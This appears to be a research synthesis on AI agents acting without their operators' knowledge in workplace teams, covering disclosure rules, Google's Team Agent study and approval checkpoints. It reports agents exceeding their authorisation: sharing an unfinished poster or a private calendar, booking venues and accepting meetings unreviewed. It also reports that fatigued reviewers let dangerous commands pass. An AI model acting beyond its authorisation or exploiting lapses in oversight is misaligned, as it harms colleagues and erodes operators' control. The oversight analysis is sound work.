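Some recipients look for signs of AI themselves, and 149 respondents in the same survey described judging senders this way. Of these, 73 complained about unreviewed output, and 76 treated stock formatting and phrasing as evidence that nobody had reviewed it. Looking for such signs probably works best on careless text. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long's experiment on public health messages, found that audiences did not suspect AI in messages of professional quality when its use was not disclosed.

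### What disclosure does to trust

People who disclose that they used AI tend to be trusted somewhat less. The main evidence is *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. The experiments compared trust in someone who disclosed using AI for a task with trust in someone who did not. The tasks included communication, analysis and art, and the people doing them included supervisors, subordinates and professors. Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment.

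Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives the size of the effect for three of the scenarios:

- Students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

These are presumably falls in average ratings, so they don't mean that 16% of students stopped trusting the professor.

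Trust fell even when people disclosed that AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a drop in legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who mentions that she now uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. In written responses, they called the practice unusual, worried that she was taking the easy route and doubted its sincerity.

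The follow-up reports that each complaint matched a different part of the theory, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because respondents had already been asked whether her behaviour was "common practice" and "sincere", so their answers were likely to use those ideas. The vignette experiment that followed is a better test. Disclosure made the person's conduct seem less typical, which made her seem less committed and less authentic, and this lowered trust. A further experiment confirmed the pattern, though it was by the same two researchers.

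Other researchers found mostly similar results. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Rae in which labels did not change how much readers trusted the quality of a text, but made its creators seem less qualified and less hard-working. Long found that disclosing AI use preserved an institution's credibility, while revealing it afterwards substantially damaged the source's trustworthiness.

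A short label may reduce trust less than a detailed one. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, one line of disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed version lowered trust, but both versions made readers check sources more often. One line would therefore be close to ideal for an agent's message, since the reader would check more without thinking worse of the sender. However, the study was small and tested news readers rather than colleagues, and its result conflicts with the much larger set of experiments by Schilke and Reimann.

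The penalty may also depend on whose name is on the message. *The transparency dilemma*, as quoted in a blog post by Glessmer (2025), claims that people trust a person who discloses AI use even less than they trust an autonomous agent doing the same task. If that holds at work, colleagues could be less suspicious of a post from "Claude" than of the same post from a manager with "written by AI" underneath. None of these experiments tested that comparison in a team channel.

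They also all concern people who chose to use AI. An operator can't choose to disclose an action she doesn't know about, so a label on an unseen action has to come from the software or from an instruction she gave beforehand. She also has a reason not to give that instruction. If she cares only about how much her colleagues trust her, disclosure lowers that trust every time, while silence lowers it more but only if someone finds out. Silence may look like the better choice for a single well-written email, but when an agent posts under her name every day, it becomes a worse choice with each message, because one odd post is enough to make colleagues wonder about the rest.

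### Which agents identify themselves

As of the end of 2025, the developers of 21 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had not documented any default disclosure, to users or third parties, that the agent was an AI. Vendors of enterprise platforms generally left it to the customer to tell people they were dealing with an AI.

The index's summary makes a stronger claim, that most agents do not disclose that they are AI. Its evidence doesn't quite support that, because the researchers used public information and did not test how the agents behaved. Some of the 21 may identify themselves as AI even though this is not documented. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also predates Claude Tag and the date the European Union's legal duty to disclose took effect.

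### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. A provider is usually the company that sells the system, but an organisation that builds an agent for its own staff also counts. In April, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) filled much of that gap in July.

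The guidelines cover colleagues as well as users. The duty applies if an agent can interact with the people instructing it or with others while it carries out a task, even if the agent starts the exchange. If a provider can't predict whom the agent will contact, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The European Commission also expects the agent to disclose whom it is acting for.

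Each way of signing in identifies either the agent or the person behind it, but not both. A message sent with the project manager's login names only her, while one from "Claude" names only the agent, and for a team agent it may be unclear who the person behind it is. Naming the employer might be legally adequate, but it would not help a colleague who wants to know whom to ask. The article itself requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission interprets it as also covering the person behind the agent, but its guidelines are not binding, so a court could require less.

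The duty under Article 50(1) doesn't cover AI output that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main correspondent, but output isn't exempt just because a human could have reviewed it. If the project manager reads her agent's draft and sends it, the recipient has no right to know that an AI wrote it, but he does if the agent sends the same words while she is asleep. It is less clear whether the duty covers silent edits to a shared document, because the guidelines define interaction as an exchange with a conversational or responsive character.

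Providers don't have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI when this is already obvious. The European Commission gives the example of an internal assistant for trained employees who know that they are using an AI. This exception would probably cover a post from a well-known team agent under its own name, but almost certainly not a post under a co-worker's name, because the exception requires that almost no doubt remain. An employer can't rely on a clause in its terms of use or a general announcement that it uses AI, and a vague word like "assistant" is not enough by itself. The Commission lists an AI label at the top of an email as one example of adequate notice.

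Article 50(2) separately requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The marks help a colleague only if he runs a detection tool. Source code is exempt, as is some technical output that stays with a limited group inside the company. The article's duties for organisations that *use* AI mainly concern deepfakes, emotion recognition and published text on matters of public interest, so they hardly affect an ordinary message between co-workers.

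The duty to identify an agent took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Kingsley Napley confirms in *The EU AI Act's transparency rules are now live* (2026). Another firm, Cobalt, notes that the amending regulation of July postponed other parts of the Act but not this one. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, a deadline that has just passed. According to a third firm, Paul, Weiss, watermark detection must work across different providers' systems from 2 February 2027.

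A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). A colleague who receives an unmarked message from an agent can complain to the national market surveillance authority, but first has to find out that an agent sent it.

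## What unseen actions do to colleagues

The best evidence on how agents affect colleagues comes from Qadri et al.'s study of Google's Team Agent. The study covers agent initiative in general, so in some cases somebody had asked for the action, and in others the whole team saw it happen. The cases therefore differ in how much of the harm came from nobody knowing what the agent was doing.

### How Google studied Team Agent

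Team Agent has its own service account and works in a team's chats, documents, code repositories and bug tracker. People can give it tasks by tagging it, but its developers also built it to act unasked. It can file bugs based on a chat discussion, schedule a meeting when one seems needed from a conversation, or send someone private feedback on the tone of a message. More than 20 teams used it over five months. The people and the agent produced over 41,000 conversational turns, including over 11,000 responses from the agent.

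In each team, an administrator chose which folders, documents and bug lists the agent could use by default. When the agent acts without a request, this administrator is the nearest thing to an operator.

In June and July 2026, three of the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the interviewees were software engineers, and the rest were program managers, research scientists and a product manager. The researchers deliberately picked people with both good and bad opinions of the agent. They asked everyone to recall a time when it helped and a time when it had a negative effect.

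The agent's core developers co-wrote the paper, which would normally be reason to discount any praise. But the researchers who ran the interviews had no part in building the agent, and the developers saw only the final findings and anonymised quotes. This separation seems to have worked reasonably well, since the paper contains plenty of unflattering material, although everyone involved worked for the same company.

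Seventeen interviews can show that something happened in a real team and how the people there made sense of it, but not how often it happens. Because the researchers asked for both good and bad examples, the balance between them in the paper is weak evidence of the balance in daily work. Four of the 17 people had used the agent for only a week, and another four for a month. Google employees are also unusually accustomed to experimental AI, and the developers deliberately gave this agent a lot of initiative to see how people would react. A product that takes less initiative, in a different kind of company, might cause fewer of these problems, or different ones.

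### Lost time

Team Agent compared versions of documents and treated people's revisions to their drafts as errors. One manager described a morning when developers came in to a batch of notifications about comments the agent had left. The comments marked passages as wrong, out of date or inconsistent with something else. People interrupted their work to read them, and in the manager's words, "it stole time away from a lot of developers that morning."

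This is probably the study's clearest case of harm from an unseen action. Nobody seems to have asked for the comments, and nobody was watching when they appeared. Someone who saw the first few could have stopped the agent before it disrupted most of the developers' morning. Instead, the developers had to find out for themselves that there was nothing to fix. The harm from a mistake like this depends less on how serious the mistake is than on how many people are notified.

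In another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, as if executives were responsible for handling them. Nobody caught the mistake at the first bug. The only harm was noise, and none of the cases at Google was nearly as severe as the data exposure at Meta.

People also lost time to behaviour they could see. Team Agent cited old or speculative notes in discussions as if they were settled policy. One participant found its messages in chat threads so distracting that the team lost focus. It also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody wanted or opened. A team can learn to ignore an agent's messages, but the unread documents could cause trouble later. The agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it could presumably cite a document that it had written and nobody had checked.

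### How much time poor AI output costs

Qadri and colleagues give no figures for the hours lost. The nearest estimates come from surveys about "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in September 2025. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and it made up an estimated 15.4% of all the work people received. Each incident took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers.

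The researchers used the time spent and the salaries people reported to calculate a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. For an organisation of 10,000 people, 40% of them affected, that is about $9 million a year. Some accounts of the survey give the $186 as the cost for every employee, which would bring the total to over $22 million.

Collins, in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects that the survey doesn't compare the work people received with what they would have received without AI. Collins has spent plenty of time fixing bad work by humans, and suspects that people who send slop made with AI would have sent slop anyway. Collins also objects that the survey counts the bad AI work that recipients noticed but ignores good AI work that saved them time. Both objections are strong, and they undermine the $9 million estimate of lost productivity.

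According to BetterUp, an incident took the recipient about 20 minutes longer than it would have taken the sender to do the work properly. (BetterUp gives the average in this comparison as 1 hour and 51 minutes.) If that is right, the company loses about 20 minutes per incident, because the sender saved most of the time that the recipient spent. But the recipient still loses the full 1 hour and 51 minutes.

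All of this relies on people's own estimates of time, which can be badly wrong. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. Recipients of workslop might instead overestimate the time they spend on it, since annoying work can feel longer than it is.

Other surveys find the same complaint at very different rates. Walla's *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026) reports an international study in which about 66% of workers had to spend extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, only 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work to the recipient. Some complained of colleagues who answer a question by pasting in an AI's response. The two percentages measure different things, so they should not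 be averaged. Southern's *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (2026) reports a warning about the same problem from Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify.

These surveys mostly concern people who chose to send something without checking it well enough, and none of them measures unseen actions. An unseen action could take longer to sort out, because the operator may have to find out what happened before she can explain it. But many such actions are small, and a mistaken comment may take only a minute to dismiss.

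The surveys are probably a better guide to what recipients think of the sender. The Decoder reports that in the BetterUp survey, 53% said workslop annoyed them and 22% said it offended them. About half thought less of the sender's creativity, ability or reliability, and 42% trusted the sender less. An operator could lose her colleagues' trust in the same way because of a message that her agent posted under her name and she never read.

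### Exposure

One participant in the Google study had an unfinished poster in the team's folder. A colleague asked in the chat how it was going, and the participant replied that it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted a link to the poster.

Access rules did not prevent the agent from sharing the link, because it was allowed to open the folder and the participant had put the poster there. But the participant wanted to decide when the others would see the poster, and a person reading "can't wait to show you" would have understood that it was not time yet. The whole team, including the poster's author, knew about the link as soon as it appeared, so the action was unseen only until it took effect. The author could object immediately, but by then everyone could already see the link.

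Participants also worried about leaks that had not happened. Some teams used a single instance of the agent, with one memory, in several channels, and one person feared that it would repeat what it had learned among 20 people to a channel of 1,500. The developers had already kept one-to-one conversations out of the agent's group context. This protected privacy, but one participant said it made the agent less useful and contrasted it with a good program manager, who can act on something she has heard in private without repeating it. Another participant pointed out that even engineers can't always tell what to share with whom, which suggests that no simple rule would solve the problem.

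*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes a similar disclosure by Liv, a personal agent that Borges built on OpenClaw and added to nine of his group chats with friends. When a friend proposed lunch on a Friday, Liv replied that the day looked fairly open apart from a family call at 11 p.m. Borges had not authorised Liv to share his schedule. He was in the chat and could see the message, but his friends could see it too.

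The evidence about Liv comes from two months of live use, exported chats containing about 16,000 messages (some from before Liv joined), and an online form filled in by twelve group members. The twelve were friends rather than colleagues, and the form asked mainly how they saw and related to Liv. Borges analysed the material alone and sells a subscription product based on the agent, so his views on how attached people become to Liv deserve some caution. The calendar message, however, is on record regardless of his theory.

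### False signals

In many team chats, an emoji under a request for help means that someone has seen it or is dealing with it. One participant's teammates read Team Agent's reactions the same way and had stopped replying to requests it had reacted to, even though the agent was "not helping me at all." The participant called this a bystander effect, after the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to someone else.

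Everyone can see the agent's thumbs-up on a request for help, but people misread what it means or don't check who left it. The lack of replies that follows is easy to miss. The person who asked may conclude that everyone is busy, and colleagues who would have helped don't know that help is still needed. The administrator who set up the agent would have no reason to suspect that the thumbs-up had done any harm.

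Once an agent reacts to some messages, people can also read meaning into its silence. A member of one of Liv's groups was hurt that the agent had not reacted to a photo of her baby.

When Liv posted something, the people in those groups also couldn't tell whether Borges had just asked for it, whether it came from an earlier instruction, or whether the agent had acted on its own initiative. In one group, he told Liv to settle on a venue with his friends and report back, and it booked one without his review. His friends could not know whether the venue reflected his taste.

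When an operator doesn't know what her agent did, her colleagues could defer to preferences that nobody holds. If a manager's agent proposes a meeting on Thursday at eight, a designer might rearrange his childcare because he thinks the manager insists on that time, when she has never seen the proposal and would have been happy with Friday. Borges and Gill point out that an operator can also disown an unpopular message by attributing it to the agent, and her colleagues have no way to check.

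### Unwanted obligations

Team Agent sometimes mistook a lively discussion for a conflict. It would summarise the two positions and ask whether the people involved would like to meet. One participant responded that they were doing fine in the chat. Another said the offer was awkward because somebody now had to turn down a meeting that neither colleague had wanted.

When an agent suggests a meeting without being asked, declining is awkward, even though everyone can see what happened. If a manager had suggested it, the others could tell the manager that they don't need to meet. With an agent there is no such person, so whoever declines appears to be refusing to talk to their colleague.

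But another participant welcomed the same kind of suggestion. That team had been going back and forth in a group chat for a long time when the agent proposed moving the discussion to a meeting. Qadri and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent can detect. It can detect how many messages people are sending, but a productive argument and a stuck one may produce the same number.

### Guarded speech and private channels

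The developers gave Team Agent a coaching function meant to keep communication healthy. The agent took one sarcastic joke literally and privately objected to its language and mood. Several participants were shocked to get messages about their tone, or to hear of them. One felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid complaints from the agent. Another compared the agent to Big Brother and thought their team might be using its chat less since the agent arrived.

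One participant described moving sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to a private chat without the agent. Another had long tried to keep the team's chat candid and felt that the agent's presence undercut this. That participant wanted a private space just to preserve some autonomy.

Private messages are the easiest actions for an operator to miss, because only the recipient sees them. An administrator could switch on the coaching function in good faith and never learn that the agent had reprimanded someone for a joke. It is also easy to miss when discomfort leads colleagues to move their conversations to side channels. Colleagues outside the private chat then miss what people say there, and so does the agent, which makes it more likely to act on out-of-date information.

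Employees who feared surveillance had reason to write with the agent in mind, because Team Agent commented on people's jokes and so showed that it was assessing what they wrote. Qadri and colleagues note that it did not collect or store data in a fundamentally different way from the email and chat systems employees already used, but those systems did not comment on messages. It is uncertain how far behaviour changed, because the study relies on what participants said and did not measure whether the chats became quieter or more polite.

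### Where the agent helped

One participant posted a design document in the chat, and it went unnoticed for a month. Then a tech lead asked Team Agent to find a good design document, and it returned this one, which the lead approved. The agent's action benefited a colleague who had not asked for anything. But the lead had requested the search and saw the result, so this case doesn't support agents acting unasked.

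Other benefits came from the agent's own initiative. When two people were dominating a channel with 1,500 members, it suggested that they continue in a thread. This may have embarrassed them slightly, but it spared many others the interruptions. It privately told one participant that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and the participant was pleased to know. It also found a bug in a way that another participant thought no human would have tried.

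Some teams welcomed the agent. One gave it a name and female pronouns, and a member of another compared it to a puppy that was not yet trustworthy but had potential. Participants who felt their team had chosen the experiment were more forgiving of the agent's mistakes than one who felt somebody had imposed the experiment. A few wanted the agent to take more initiative, for example by pressing colleagues to finish open tasks or challenging a weak argument. The manager who described the developers' lost morning disliked any praise from the agent, but could imagine it usefully correcting a manager whom nobody else dared to criticise.

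The same manager also called the agent a "lifesaver". The participants therefore don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents, and the same feature often both helped and harmed. A team that switched off all unprompted behaviour would keep the search that found the design document and avoid the mistaken comments and the 16 tagged bugs, but it would lose the nudge in the crowded channel and perhaps the discovery of the bug. Qadri and colleagues would instead have the agent earn its autonomy in stages.

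### Opinions over several weeks

First impressions of an agent may not last, and a team with a low opinion of it isn't necessarily doing badly. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) placed an agent called Alex Ivy in 17 teams of students on an education course at an American university. The analysis covers 48 students. Each team spent about ten minutes a week solving a problem in a chat. The agent spoke when software detected a trigger, such as a quick consensus or a silent member, and never at a student's request. Nine teams had a version that questioned their ideas, and eight had a supportive version that drew in quieter members.

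Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful in every session. The gap was large, about one and a half standard deviations, but with so few teams it could plausibly be anywhere from about half a standard deviation to more than two and a half. Students' ratings of their own teamwork improved with the supportive agent, though. Those teams began with lower ratings than the other teams for how well they combined ideas and handled disagreement, and ended with higher ones.

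The supportive agent may gradually have taught people to include each other. Or the teams may have bonded over an agent they found irritating, which some students called an "annoying cheerleader". The teams that rated their agent least helpful improved the most, which fits the second explanation, though this pattern is hard to separate from the difference between the two versions. Every team had an agent, so the experiment can't show whether either version was better than leaving the students alone.

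Students' ratings also depended on what the agent had done that week rather than on how much they had trusted AI beforehand. They found it more helpful in sessions when it wrote more. Participants at Google complained that the agent wrote too much, but the settings were very different. An extra idea is welcome in a ten-minute exercise on a single problem, but in a work channel it interrupts people who are busy with something else.

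The evidence is also weaker because the researchers revised the agent after the first session and excluded two sessions from the main analysis, one because of a technical fault and the other because its task instructions were much longer. The students could see everything the agent did, and it had no operator who could be unaware of its actions, so the experiment is most relevant to unprompted replies in a channel that everybody reads.

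### How colleagues judge the operator

An agent's initiative can also change how colleagues see the person it works for. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people four videos of an office meeting. In each, a team lead discusses customer feedback and holiday plans with three team members and an AI called TAI, represented by a Bluetooth speaker in a decorated pot. TAI gives either good or poor advice, and either waits for the lead to address it or interrupts. Half of the participants answered as the lead and half as team members. The table gives the second group's average ratings.

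| TAI's behaviour | Lead's sense of accountability (1–7) | Lead's autonomy (1–5) | TAI seen as a superior (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor advice, only when asked | 5.92 | 3.99 | 1.76 |
| Poor advice, unasked | 6.00 | 3.89 | 1.52 |
| Good advice, only when asked | 5.37 | 3.59 | 2.52 |
| Good advice, unasked | 4.16 | 2.40 | 4.48 |

When TAI gave good advice, interrupting made the lead seem much less accountable and less free to make decisions than waiting did. One participant described him as "TAI's assistant". When the advice was poor, it made little difference whether TAI waited. An agent can therefore harm its operator's standing by interrupting with good advice.

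The script probably exaggerates this. In the video with good unasked advice, TAI repeatedly finishes the lead's sentences, so viewers may have been reacting to rudeness as much as to initiative. An agent that posts a useful comment in a document overnight doesn't interrupt anyone. The participants were also rating strangers in short scripted scenes, and might be more generous to a lead they had known for years.

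The lead made a good impression when TAI gave poor advice because the team watched him correct it. Participants saw him as guiding the AI and staying in charge of the meeting. An operator who doesn't know her agent has given bad advice can't correct it, so her colleagues would have no reason to give her the same credit.

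## When the operator is asked or told

Software that runs an agent can ask the operator before an action takes effect, tell her immediately afterward, mention the action in a later digest, or only record it in a log.

Suppose a project manager's agent misreads a supplier's email at ten in the evening and posts that the launch has moved to 14 May, when the supplier had only proposed that date.

| Option | What the project manager sees | What she can still prevent |
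|---|---|---|
| Ask before | A request showing the post, which waits for her answer | The post itself |
| Tell at once | A notice at ten, with the post already up | Much of what colleagues would do because of it, if she looks at her phone |
| Tell in a digest | A line in a summary at nine the next morning | Whatever colleagues have not yet done by nine |
| Only record | Nothing, until somebody complains | A repeat of the mistake |

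A system can also act unless a person vetoes the action, which falls between asking and telling. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) lists this as a standard form of human oversight. The agent might announce the post and wait ten minutes before sending it. This works like an approval if the project manager is at her desk, but if she is asleep, her silence still counts as consent.

### Why approval has to come before sending

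The project manager can delete the post, but the designer who read it at half past ten may already have cancelled a booking. People who read a message still know what it said after it is deleted, whether it contained a launch date or Shane Mac's bank balances. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a checkpoint placed after a message has gone out "records consent too late". They add that an organisation can restore an earlier version of its code, but a message about that code remains public.

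Holding a message for the user's approval seems to work when the software does it. In the evaluation of the personal assistant Fo, Olieslagers and colleagues found that the assistant decided to send much the same unrequested emails with its guardrails as without them, but the guardrail held each one so the user could refuse. When a booking brought a new fee, Fo asked the user first, while the base model agreed to the fee and gave her the same information afterwards, when she could no longer refuse it.

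A guardrail only covers the kinds of action its designers thought of. Fo had no guardrail for accepting a meeting in an email thread that the user had handed over, and in that situation it committed the user to meetings as readily as the version with no guardrails did.

### Which actions justify a question

When deciding whether to ask the operator, the software should give the most weight to four things: how many people the action reaches, whether anyone can reverse it, how sensitive the content is, and how unsure the agent is. Shi and DiFranzo would focus human attention in similar places. They found that only 6 of 63 public documents and papers clearly described where checkpoints were placed.

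Whether an action can be undone depends on the software as well as the action. When Google's Team Agent set off a cascade of edits in a shared document, the editing software gave people no easy way to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's and roll them back, according to Qadri and colleagues. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission requests make clear whether the action can be undone.

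Uncertainty is the hardest of the four to use, because the software has to get it from the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. But an agent can misread a situation without registering any doubt, as Team Agent probably did when it posted a link to the unfinished poster. A rule based on reach or sensitivity would still apply.

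Some engineers are already more cautious about their agent's messages to other people than about its other work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) profiles customers who let an automated check approve their coding agent's commands. One customer, at the driverless-car company Nuro, uses the check for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews another person's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. An engineering manager at Garner Health set the check not to approve Slack messages or emails. Anthropic published these profiles to promote the check, so the customers' reservations are stronger evidence than their praise.

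### An illustrative calculation

Asking before every message would be a simple rule, but a busy agent might post forty routine updates a day. Whether a question is worth asking depends on whether it saves colleagues more time than it costs the operator:

d × p × H > r

Here *p* is the chance the action is wrong, *d* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, *H* is the minutes colleagues lose to each error, and *r* is the minutes each review takes. The figures below are invented for illustration.

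Suppose 2% of an agent's posts are wrong, the operator catches 70% of the errors, and each review takes her half a minute. If a wrong post to a large channel would waste ten minutes for each of fifteen people, or 150 minutes in total, asking her first saves an average of 0.7 × 0.02 × 150 = 2.1 minutes per post. That is more than the half minute her review takes, so the agent should ask. If a wrong comment would waste 20 minutes of one colleague's time, asking saves only 0.28 minutes, so the comment can go in a digest instead. Asking saves time overall when an error would waste more than about 36 minutes.

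If the operator is tired of requests and catches only 10% of the errors, the saving on the large post falls to 0.3 minutes, and asking takes more time than it saves. The post could still do as much harm as before, so it makes sense to restore her attention, for instance by asking about fewer things. If the agent can tell that a particular comment has a 10% chance of being wrong, asking an attentive operator is worthwhile even when an error would waste only 20 minutes, because the saving rises to 1.4 minutes.

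The formula adds up different people's minutes. The operator spends the half minute and her colleagues save the two minutes, so an operator who counts only her own time has little reason to turn approvals on. This is a good argument for having the employer set the rule.

It also leaves out delay, which matters if a post is useless by morning, and harm that can't be measured in minutes. Mac's executives may have needed only a minute to read his finances, so sensitive content needs its own rule.

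The choice between an immediate notice and a digest depends on how quickly the harm grows and whether the operator will see the notice in time, so the formula doesn't help with it either. At Google, an overnight notice about the mistaken comments would have helped only if somebody had read it before the developers came in.

### Approval fatigue

The result is very sensitive to *d*, and studies disagree widely about how large it is.

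Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. The high rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if only 2% were bad. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is stronger evidence of carelessness, although people may just disagree with a plan more often than with a single command.

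Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore lowered the detection rate, but it was already poor near the start. If *d* is 17%, asking about the 150-minute post would barely be worthwhile, and at 5% it clearly would not be.

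The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) got a much better result from people with no software background. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve or refuse each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. They most often refused a public post saying that the user was travelling (27 of 34 participants) and least often refused an unrequested call to the airport (four of 34).

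Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret commands. Yan's participants could also stay alert more easily, because more than a third of the requests were bad and reviewing them took only a couple of minutes. An operator reviewing her agent's messages would probably do better than Anthropic's testers, because messages are easier to read than commands, but worse than Yan's participants, because errors would be much rarer.

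Reducing the number of prompts didn't help people catch overreaching actions in Yan's study. A second group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They saw fewer prompts than the first group (10.9 on average, compared with 18) but approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they saw (two thirds, compared with 40%). Perhaps having written a rule made people feel that the system had already screened the requests. The groups aren't directly comparable, because the second group saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

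Studies of working developers also find that many review agents' work loosely. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code changes proposed by agents, found that scrutiny declined over time and that 65% of the reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five percentage points became more approving. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review an agent's code still often approve some of its actions without a close look, compared with 67% of less careful reviewers, a difference that is not reliable. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved without close review more often than those who did not, even after adjusting for how much they used agents. These are self-reported habits, but they give little reason to expect that warning an operator about risks would make them read more carefully.

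Some users let agents act without permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

Asking about everything could even be less safe than asking selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose reliability is perfect for the first 25 requests, then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. In a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't direct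 evidence about real people. But it is reasonable to assume that attention runs out, and Anthropic's testers behaved roughly that way.

### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions individually but interrupt it more often. A summary of *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its agents, reports that new users of the coding agent let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also stopped the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the rest at the outset, so this doesn't prove that experience caused the difference.

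Watching an agent and stepping in when it goes wrong is a reasonable way to supervise code that appears on screen, but it doesn't work for a message the agent sends while the operator is at dinner. An experienced operator who supervises an agent with access to her email the same way could miss more of its actions than a beginner would.

A question from the agent can reach an operator who isn't watching. Cosmic, a software company writing about the same research, reports that Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. This is encouraging, but an agent can ask only about the doubts it notices.

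Colleagues can't easily guess how closely an operator was watching the agent. When Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in eleven kinds of work, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Two people on the same team could give an agent the same task and supervise it quite differently.

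### When people accept an interruption

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested the timing of interruptions in a code editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers work. Over five working days, an assistant suggested code improvements to 15 professional developers at three kinds of moment. "Engaged" means the developer opened the suggestion, whether or not they used it.

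| Moment | Offers | Engaged | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed (saved a finished set of changes) | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After the developer gave the AI an ambiguous instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Kuo and colleagues conclude that people are more receptive at natural breaks in their work. This is plausible, but the offers differed in content as well as timing. A developer who has just rejected an AI edit may be tired of AI suggestions, whatever the moment. The gap between 52% and 46% could easily be due to chance. Engagement stayed steady over the five days, but the number of machines in active use fell from 18 to 8, so the people who found the assistant annoying may have left.

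Other developers also say they prefer occasional check-ins to constant ones. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent asks for input, 11 wanted check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

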